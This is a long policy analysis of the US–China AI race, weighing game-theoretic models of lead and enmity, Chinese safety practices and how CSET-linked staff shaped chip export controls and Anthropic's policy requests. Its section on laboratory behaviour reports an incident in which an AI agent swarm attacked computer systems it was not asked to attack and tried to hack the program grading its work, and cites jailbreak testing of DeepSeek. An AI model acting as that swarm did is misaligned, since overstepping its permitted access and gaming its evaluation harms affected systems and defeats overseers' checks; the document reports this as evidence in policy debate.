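Suppose, for illustration, that enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, which puts the leader's safety level at 0.2. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to 0.1, but winning that way is worth 0.1 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.2 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by competing. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.3, the second team would compete, because it could win with a safety level of 0.2, which is better than the 0.15 it would get by holding back.

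| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |

*Illustrative values only.*

Doubling the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the leader's safety level. But if the measures that double the lead also double the enmity, the safety level does not change.

So the model conditionally supports Anthropic's basic claim. Ding cited the same paper for his doubts, but the line he quoted is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead. It describes a version of the model in which each team knows only its own capability, and adding teams raises the danger in some circumstances and lowers it in others.

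The model measures a lead against the speed a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. Converting that lead into months requires knowing how much time this would save, and nobody does. If dropping precautions would save one year, a six-month lead is a D of 0.5, which at an enmity of 0.5 already allows complete safety, so a longer lead adds nothing. If dropping precautions would save four years, a 24-month lead is also a D of 0.5, and at an enmity of 1 the leader's safety level would be only 0.5. Anthropic does not estimate how much time careful development takes, so it is hard to say whether a lead of 12 to 24 months would be too little, enough, or more than enough.

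### Hostility can cancel a lead

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same level of enmity, but the calculation above uses only the second team's. If China is in second place, the relevant enmity is how bad the Chinese leadership thinks an American victory would be.

People who want a US lead have given China reasons to think that such a lead would be very bad for it. Amodei's "eternal 1991" would leave China permanently behind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the underlying belief the dominance doctrine. Its adherents believe that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI could easily neutralise opponents' defences. A Chinese official who believed this would put enmity close to 1.

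Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that an overwhelming American lead might make China think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became lasting. China has also reacted with suspicion to offers of restraint. When American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

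But hostility would have to rise a great deal to cancel the lead Anthropic wants. If "at least several months" means about six, a lead of 12 to 24 months is two to four times as large. The model's measure of hostility, enmity, cannot exceed 1, so if it starts at 0.6 it can grow by only two-thirds, and the larger lead still leaves everyone safer. Hostility could cancel the gain only if relations started out fairly good, and few people would describe relations between the United States and China that way.

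This defence is limited because Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival win. They also let the second team respond only by building faster with fewer precautions. A government that hostile could also turn to sabotage or war.

### Whether China is racing to build AGI

The Chinese government's published plans suggest it does not currently see AI as a contest for permanent dominance. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government commits only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted move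 to take central control of the country's compute, which a state-led AGI project would need.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China is not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it wants to beat the US to superintelligence. The two sources are not fully independent, because Rendall and colleagues rely heavily on the work of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the paper on which the Transformer article is based.

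The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. Transformer argues that Chinese companies spend a fraction of what Western laboratories do, and compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a start-up, and Alibaba plans to spend many times more. Anthropic says that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, and that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

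These findings affect different parts of the model. How close China gets depends mostly on its companies, which are trying to reach the frontier whatever the government plans. Enmity depends more on the government. If officials in Beijing think of AI as being like electricity, they have little reason to take large risks to be first, and a modest American lead would be enough to keep development careful.

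Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, and American policy could encourage that idea. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan just as a 2025 conference was being held in Shanghai. The plan opens with the claim that the US is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at the conference said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is only one person's comment, but it describes how hostility might reduce safety.

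### The closest rival may be American

The competitors in the model are teams, and D is the gap between the best two, wherever they are. If both are American, a longer lead over China does not change D.

The leading American AI developers currently seem to be close together. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and beating OpenAI, while a handful of technology companies fought over customers and investors. His evidence was mainly commercial, such as Anthropic's two consecutive profitable quarters, so it shows who was ahead but not by how many months. But Amodei wrote the same month that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, which suggests that no American developer has a large lead.

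Anthropic does not expect this to change even if it gets the policies it wants. In the favourable scenario in *2028*, a small number of American laboratories lead the world. An Anthropic pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues cite predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A company that believes this would have a strong reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry.

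Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much such competition matters. In the model, three laboratories divide their compute between customers, research on stronger models, and safety. Each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates, because a catastrophe would ruin all of them. Based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan assumed that racing laboratories would take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

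The absolute numbers are only as reliable as the scenario behind them, but the comparisons are informative. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. Requiring every laboratory to use 25% of its compute for safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54% if they keep racing. Gan applied these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties or limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

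Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capabilities research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But foreign rivals could read the research too, so a government that wanted to keep its lead over China would have to forbid such publication, even though it would make competition among its own companies safer.

Close competitors can still be careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Both firms race when the risk is low. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and two firms that are exactly level can both pause until safety research catches up. Neither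 needs a lead to be careful, because each knows the other also wants to avoid the disaster. In the same equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind always races.

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. In Armstrong's 2013 model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, because nobody can tell how much safety they would have to give up to win. In the newer model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a hidden lead before its rival can respond. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and adjust. AI companies release new systems every few months and react to each other's releases, so the newer model is closer to their situation, though it has only two firms.

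The lead over China still matters. A government could impose a common rule on its own companies, and it would probably be more willing to do so if no foreign laboratory was about to overtake them. The objection is weaker against the part of Anthropic's claim about governments' reluctance to regulate than against the part about companies. A lead therefore improves safety mainly by making regulation easier, and the benefit depends on governments actually regulating.

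### How competitors behave

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave in a race, rather than modelling rational competitors. In the experiment, 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

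The data did not support either of the researchers' predictions, that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, they found that players took more risks when behind and fewer when ahead. The most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one.

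This gives Anthropic only limited support. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). It also applied to pairs in which both players had just chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, a bigger lead was, if anything, associated with slightly more risk-taking, so people who get ahead by taking risks may keep taking them. The risks in the game also fell only on the player who took them, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone.

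Anthropic's evidence about real laboratories concerns Chinese safety practices. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had disclosed results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with a common jailbreaking technique (phrasing requests to get round a model's safeguards). The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. A newer, independent assessment found in April 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons far more often than the leading American models did.

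The gap in refusal rates looks real, since it appears in models from two companies and in two separate assessments. But refusal rates measure protection against misuse, and they matter less for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. A DeepSeek model that reliably refused harmful requests would still be dangerous once its weights were published if it could help someone make a weapon.

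The most worrying public evidence of 2026 on loss of control comes from the US. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the program grading its work. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents show that being ahead has not kept the leaders' own systems under control. They do not show that American laboratories are more careless, because those laboratories have more powerful agents, and Chinese laboratories that publish few safety results might not disclose such incidents.

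The Chinese figures suggest that a Chinese laboratory would take fewer precautions if it reached transformative AI first, which is a reason to keep it from doing so. Anthropic uses them to argue that American companies become careless when Chinese ones get close, but the figures do not show this. Checking that claim would require comparing how thoroughly American companies tested their models when their lead was wide and when it was narrow, which Anthropic does not do.

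If laboratories behave like the players in the experiment, a wider lead would also make the followers less careful. This does no harm in the 2013 model, where only the winner's AI matters. In reality, a Chinese laboratory two years behind will build equally dangerous systems two years later. A lead postpones the danger, and American developers would have to use the time to find safety methods that the followers will adopt, or defences that work if they don't.

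### The case against racing, and a reply

Rendall and colleagues go further than Ding and argue that the US should not provoke a race at all, because a race would carry three dangers. The first is that the US might lose.

The second is war. Racing would speed up the automation of weapons and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so both sides might overestimate their strength. If a government feared that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or stop its missiles, it might be quick to fire. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that either country would start a preventive war over AI itself, since officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres is extremely risky. They think a race would worsen the existing danger of a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories.

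They think the third danger, losing control of AI, could be the worst. A race leaves less time for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and draws money and researchers away from it. A race also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. The developer most willing to ignore the risks may also finish first.

Aschenbrenner argued that with a healthy lead, the US could "cash in" part of it to get safety right, for example by putting extra work into alignment at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this rests on many assumptions. China would have to refrain from attacking while the US reached superintelligence, and then either accept American safety rules or be overthrown without unacceptable harm. The American government would have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that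 in an administration that seeks "global AI dominance". An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the US.

The best reply is that a country can have a lead without racing. Export controls widen the gap by slowing the follower, so the leader does not have to go any faster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed using that gap to slow down. He now thinks AI is improving too fast for safety work to keep up, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His plan has three steps:

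1. Outside evaluators work inside each AI company with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments' help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to Bauschard, Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. In May, Anthropic asked for a lead of 12 to 24 months without suggesting that anyone should slow down. Amodei's argument gives that target a purpose it lacked then, and the target is as long as the "extra year or two" he wants for alignment.

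It also answers part of the objection to Aschenbrenner, since the head of a leading developer is offering to use the lead to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh name Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among the other executives who have backed the idea. But the accord that the companies signed later that month lets each of them go as fast as it likes. Rendall and colleagues also note that the Trump administration cites the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate.

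Each month of delay would also shorten the American lead if China keeps going, though Amodei says that pacing would not sacrifice it. With a six-month lead, a six-month pause would end in the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic warned about. With a 24-month lead, developers could pause for 12 months and still be 12 months ahead, but they could do so only once. Bauschard also thinks Amodei treats AI inconsistently, as something that may escape human control when he writes about safety and as an obedient weapon when he writes about China. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes of alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing", which is hard to reconcile with his account of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident in the same essay.

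A slowdown longer than the lead would need China's agreement. CFR quotes a similar view from Anthropic, that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to take part. Rendall and colleagues think countries could start by sharing safety research, because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the US told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American developers could similarly share safety research while China is still denied chips, so this proposal is compatible with a lead.

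Checking that China kept to a speed limit would be harder to combine with the controls. One possible method is to build verification into the chips themselves, but Ding warns that tighter chip controls would undermine this kind of cooperation in particular. The more the controls push Chinese laboratories towards Huawei's chips, the less useful a checking mechanism in American chips would be. Ding accepts that the controls might be worthwhile despite this drawback, but he thinks Anthropic should acknowledge it.

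## How staff, funders and think tanks carried the argument into government

The case for chip controls reached the White House before Anthropic had a product to sell. A foundation that feared an AI catastrophe funded a think tank on technology and security. Several of the think tank's staff joined the Biden administration and helped write the October 2022 controls. One of them now runs Anthropic's national security policy.

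### The grant that launched CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The foundation explained in its grant report, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, that it expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI, and thought the outcome would depend on how well officials understood the technology and its dangers.

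Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, had argued in his report *Technology Roulette* that security officials pay too much attention to technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. Open Philanthropy agreed, warning that a "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make the worst dangers of AI much worse, including arms races and first strikes by countries afraid of losing their weapons. In 2019, then, Open Philanthropy's view of superiority was closer to that of Anthropic's present critics than to the view in *2028*.

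Open Philanthropy was candid about wanting CSET's staff to move into government, and one of the centre's listed goals was to prepare them for key policy jobs. CSET later reported that former staff were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. It also reported that its funding for 2019 to 2025 had passed $100 million, most of it from Open Philanthropy.

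Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, described Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, as a former head of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy considered Matheny unusually attentive to the risks of new technology, and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He went to the White House in March 2021. That August, Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million for CSET. The funding continued even though Matheny's caution had been much of the reason for it, but Open Philanthropy may have reconsidered and been satisfied.

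### From CSET to the White House

Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on government records showing that Matheny hired his colleague Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cyber security, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. That law lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. A third CSET fellow, Tarun Chhabra, joined the National Security Council and led the development of export-control policy there, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*.

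| | Before the Biden administration | In the White House | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Researcher on existential risk at Oxford; head of IARPA; founding director of CSET | March 2021 to June 2022, in several senior technology posts | Chief executive of RAND; member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until the end of 2023 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Pentagon speechwriter; National Security Council; Brookings; senior fellow at CSET | 2021 to 2025, coordinator for technology and national security | Head of national security policy at Anthropic |
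| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown professor; CSET fellow from its founding | 2021 to 2025, ending as special adviser on AI | Professor at Johns Hopkins; adviser to Anthropic and other AI and cyber companies |

The table combines several biographies, including the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026) and the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy*. VentureBeat is the source for Matheny's place on the trust, which is meant to keep Anthropic to its public-benefit mission.

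Open Philanthropy's funding for CSET gave Matheny, Chhabra and people like them a place to work on AI together, shortly before a new administration needed staff. Matheny and Chhabra had both already held senior security jobs, so the foundation did not make their careers.

### How the October 2022 controls came about

Buchanan said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, that he was convinced by a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve predictably as developers increase their computing power, data and size. Its authors included Dario Amodei and others who later left OpenAI to found Anthropic. That summer Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* magazine that the US should worry less about who had the most data and more about who had the most computing power. Anthropic's future founders had therefore supplied the technical premise of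 the controls.

In 2021 a handful of officials who shared this conviction arrived at the White House. Buchanan names himself, Chhabra, Saif Khan, Teddy Collins and Chris McGuire. McGuire later wrote the study of Huawei's chip production whose figures match those in Anthropic's *2028*. He helped to design the policy these figures support, so they are not an outside check on it, though that does not make them wrong.

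The group took its case to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, while Covid, Afghanistan and then Ukraine occupied almost everyone else. Other departments also had to agree, which took until autumn 2022. In September Sullivan gave a speech calling for as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. The controls followed on 7 October, according to a Lawfare article defending their timing.

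Buchanan would have gone further than the administration did. It could have extended American law to block sales of foreign-made chipmaking machines, as it did with chips, instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments. It also did not restrict high-bandwidth memory for another two years, and in 2023 it had to change how it measured chips because its first limits had missed some important ones.

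Sources disagree about how much the controls owed to expectations of AGI. According to Transformer, part of the motive was fear that the first country to build AGI would gain permanent dominance. Buchanan says the policy did not depend on that assumption, and that the official justification rested on other uses of the chips, such as nuclear weapons design and codebreaking. He is probably right about the justification, but it does not explain why the officials who pushed for chip controls were the ones who had read the scaling-laws paper, when plenty of officials cared about nuclear weapons in 2021.

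It is harder to say whether the controls went against the warning in the 2019 grant. Seeking the largest possible lead sounds much like pursuing superiority, but the pursuit wasn't single-minded. The same administration set up an AI Safety Institute to test models and, in October 2023, ordered developers to report their safety results. Buchanan also holds that a lead in compute only gives a country time, and that the country gets "zero points" for the lead if it wastes that time.

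### RAND, Horizon and the 2023 order

The network had grown by 2023. Matheny was running RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, according to a Politico summary reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023). Politico called RAND researchers "a driving force" behind the new reporting requirements for AI developers.

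Open Philanthropy also gave $2.9 million to start the Horizon Institute for Public Service, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year placements. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* lists Senate offices, congressional committees, the Defense Department, RAND and Brookings among the hosts. Lazzaro (October 2023) relayed Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

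Georgetown kept paying Buchanan while he worked in the White House, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers paid for his work. Horizon's fellows, by contrast, worked in public offices on a private foundation's money, which is easier to object to.

### Whether the influence was undue

In 2024 the left-wing magazine Jacobin published *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*. The article blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good and is behind much of the funding for AI risk. It argued that CSET had all but directed the 2022 export controls, because senior officials with CSET connections had already written about using such controls to hold back Chinese AI.

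Republicans attacked the same people for a different reason. Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that big AI companies were shaping Biden's policy "from the inside" to protect themselves from competition. Cruz named Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. His stake had reportedly grown to around $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

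The dates weaken the financial version of the charge. Open Philanthropy created CSET two years before Anthropic existed, so it can't have done so to help the company. The stake could have influenced the 2021 grants, though the Washington Examiner acknowledges that such links do not prove that donors dictated anyone's views. Anthropic also had no obvious interest in the controls in 2022, when it had no customers for Chinese companies to take. The newspaper also reports that Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep the controls and that the administration rescinded them, but the rule it withdrew was a later one on worldwide chip sales. The 2022 controls on China remained in force after that rule was withdrawn.

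People close to the policy offer a defence based on expertise. Buchanan says he answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts. In his experience, officials who understood the chip supply chain, which may be the most complicated on earth, could win arguments against companies with far more money. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, told VentureBeat that defence officials had worked on AI risk long before effective altruists got involved, and that nobody had duped them.

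Defenders can also point to support in Congress. Both parties welcomed the controls, as The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) recounts, and Republicans wanted more of them. The Commerce Department kept adding rules until January 2025. With that much support, the policy hardly looks like something a foundation got adopted without the knowledge of elected representatives.

But later support for the controls does not show that they would have happened anyway, and Buchanan's account suggests otherwise. He says few people cared about AI in 2021, and he is proud that the government acted before the rest of the world paid attention. Without the CSET group, the US might well have restricted chips later or less strictly. So the influence was real, and Open Philanthropy had said in advance how it meant to gain it. The donor had no commercial motive in 2019, but whether the influence was undue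 depends mostly on whether a rich donor should be able to buy this much official attention for a concern, even a well-founded one.

### Why security arguments travel further

The Biden administration's two main AI policies, the chip controls and the 2023 order on safety reporting, came from overlapping groups of people with the same funder. Republicans welcomed the chip controls but treated the order as a scandal. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) complained of RAND's "outsized role" in drafting the order and of "woke" safety standards. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

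The burden on companies can hardly explain the difference. According to Buchanan, one chief executive estimated that complying with the order took one employee about a day a year. Nvidia lost a large part of the Chinese market because of the controls. The target mattered more, since the controls were aimed at China and the order at American firms. AI had also become more partisan by late 2023, so the comparison is imperfect.

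Presidents can also act on security arguments using powers they already have. A president can restrict exports without a new law, whereas a duty to test AI models before release would normally need one. The Biden administration's main safety measure for American developers was a reporting requirement. Its lawyers avoided the need for a new law by basing the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War national security law for mobilising industry.

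Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, describes "an open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Sacks was speaking to Transformer for its summary of *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors. The paper traces the history of the race argument through advertisements, company submissions and congressional hearings, and compares the argument with the policies each speaker wanted.

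In this account, American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software to the Pentagon, used these fears to argue for a larger military AI budget, and the Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic used the same fears to argue for strict chip controls, Nvidia to argue against such controls, and other companies to resist regulation. Since companies have used the same argument for opposite policies, its success is weak evidence about whether any of those policies is right.

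This method can establish who made the argument and what they stood to gain, but not how many officials it persuaded or whether the people making it believed it. Transformer accepts that some did. In an earlier paper, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and blamed the idea that China is racing towards superintelligence almost entirely on "US-associated actors". The summary also wrongly includes model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model, in the October 2022 rules. The US did not control those until January 2025.

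Two of the paper's four authors have a conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving funds Transformer, which one of them edits, and the journalism centre where the other, who wrote the summary, works. The funding does not seem to have protected the foundation from criticism, since the article criticises its past grants, but one donor has paid for much of the work on both sides of this dispute.

### Safety groups adopt the language of security

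*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the best-known attempt by a safety group to make its case in geopolitical terms. Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that in 2023 organised a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His co-authors were Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. Two months before the paper appeared, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to the new president that read "America Must Win the AI War".

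The strategy borrows from the Cold War and has three parts:

- **Deterrence.** If one country made a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would feel threatened enough to sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by striking data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and expect the threat to discourage such bids.
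- **Non-proliferation.** Governments would track advanced chips much as they track uranium, and guard the weights of powerful models, to keep both away from terrorists.
- **Competitiveness.** The US would make more chips at home and put AI to use in its economy and armed forces.

The paper uses the language of the security establishment but advises against racing. It opposes a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China would see it coming and respond. Hendrycks could thus tell hawks, in their own terms, that rushing for dominance would make America less safe, a view close to Open Philanthropy's in 2019.

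The strategy relies on the threat of attacks on a rival's data centres to keep the peace, although safety advocates would normally count such attacks among the disasters to avoid. It also works only if each side can see what the other is building and knows where to stop. Loss of control, the original reason for concern, becomes one item in a plan for managing rivalry between states.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, doubted that new vocabulary would help safety groups much. Writing after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, he argued that officials would soon notice the same people making the same requests under a new name. He thought advocates who adopted the term "security" would need to say which old proposals they were giving up, and that the label did not really fit if they still worried about race dynamics and turning AI into a military matter. Some had already added secure data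 centres and tough export controls to their programme, but he thought this had not rid them of their reputation as Biden-era regulators.

What happened to Biden's two policies supports Leicht's argument. Republicans backed the chip controls because they already wanted to hold China back. They didn't come to share the worry about AI accidents that had brought Open Philanthropy to the subject, so their support did not extend to the other policy.

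A reader replying to Leicht pointed to the American scientists who campaigned for a nuclear test ban in the 1950s. They had moral objections to the weapons, but found they had to support nuclear deterrence to be heard. When equally qualified scientists then disputed whether a ban would work, the public lost some of its faith in scientists as objective experts.

### Fewer neutral experts

Leicht also argues that advisers who had once seemed neutral came to look like lobbyists for a cause. In 2023, he says, politicians knew they did not understand AI and welcomed anyone who could explain it. Safety advocates offered both an explanation and a warning. This worked best with Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, who founded the first AI Safety Institute and hosted the first safety summit. By 2025 politicians believed they understood AI, and an aide could find out in one search which side an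 expert had taken over SB 1047, California's failed AI safety bill.

Hiring by AI companies has added to the problem. Besides Chhabra and Buchanan, Anthropic has recruited Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. Open Philanthropy's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. Anthropic has also announced that Richard Fontaine would join its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that works on defence and China.

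Companies other than Anthropic have also hired former Biden officials. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks such moves, has counted 98 senior officials who went to companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. The count covers every kind of official and does not show how many went elsewhere. Most of those who had worked on AI at the top of the administration went to universities and think tanks, according to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*.

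Jeffrey Ding thinks the hiring has reduced criticism. Two weeks after *2028* appeared, he wrote in ChinAI that he would have expected more debate when one of the world's most valuable private companies published a paper with so many holes. He suggested that many of the people best placed to criticise it now work for Anthropic or hope to. He gave no names or numbers, and criticism that people chose not to write is hard to count. But the incentive he describes is real, and it also affects many people Anthropic never hires.

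One later appointment fits his description. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace until July 2026. While there, he and a colleague wrote that officials in Washington kept asking whether America or China was winning the AI race, when the winner was AI itself and nobody was ready for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* reported that in August he became the company's head of global affairs, a job that includes its relations with the US government. He may argue for the same view inside the company, but officials can no longer turn to him for an independent opinion of Anthropic's China policy.

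## What Anthropic has asked for on chips, Chinese rivals and trade

In early 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to close specific gaps in the chip rules. By September 2026 it had accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its models, urged Washington to promote American AI abroad, and left a trade association that was opposing new export controls.

### Gaps in the chip rules

Anthropic (2025) responded on 6 March to the Trump administration's call for ideas for an AI Action Plan, saying that AI able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as soon as late 2026. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, counted six recommendations in the response. Anthropic put government testing of AI models first and export controls second. It also asked for better security at AI laboratories, 50 gigawatts of new electricity supply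 for AI by 2027, and AI tools throughout the federal government.

Some of the chip requests concerned the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 faced few restrictions and adversaries in Tier 3 faced strict ones, while most of the world fell into Tier 2 and could buy advanced chips within limits. Anthropic made four specific requests:

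- **Control the H20.** Nvidia introduced this chip in 2024 for sale to China, and the existing rules did not cover it. It is weaker than Nvidia's H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text. That matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the better ones.
- **Require anti-smuggling agreements.** A country at high risk of smuggling would have to sign one before it could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.
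- **Review smaller orders.** Tier 2 buyers could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted a lower limit.
- **Spend more on enforcement** by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

Anthropic said that export controls slow down adversaries and help the US keep a durable lead. It credited the controls to Trump's first term and said they had been "subsequently enhanced", but did not mention that the Biden administration wrote the October 2022 rules. It also asked, without giving details, for export restrictions on "certain model weights", so its requests covered access to American models from the start.

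On 30 April, Anthropic sent comments to the Commerce Department, which it summarised in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). It repeated its requests about small orders and enforcement, but also asked the department to loosen the controls by letting Tier 2 countries with secure data centres get more chips if they signed agreements against smuggling. It warned that Chinese companies were stockpiling chips before the rule's effective date of 15 May, and that any delay would let them buy more.

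Anthropic estimated that by 2027 countries with older chips might pay ten times as much to train AI. It based its case on computing power doubling every two years. At that rate, a tenfold gap takes between six and seven years to develop, so the estimate assumes that the controls limit China to chips of roughly 2020's standard, which is about the limit set by the October 2022 rules.

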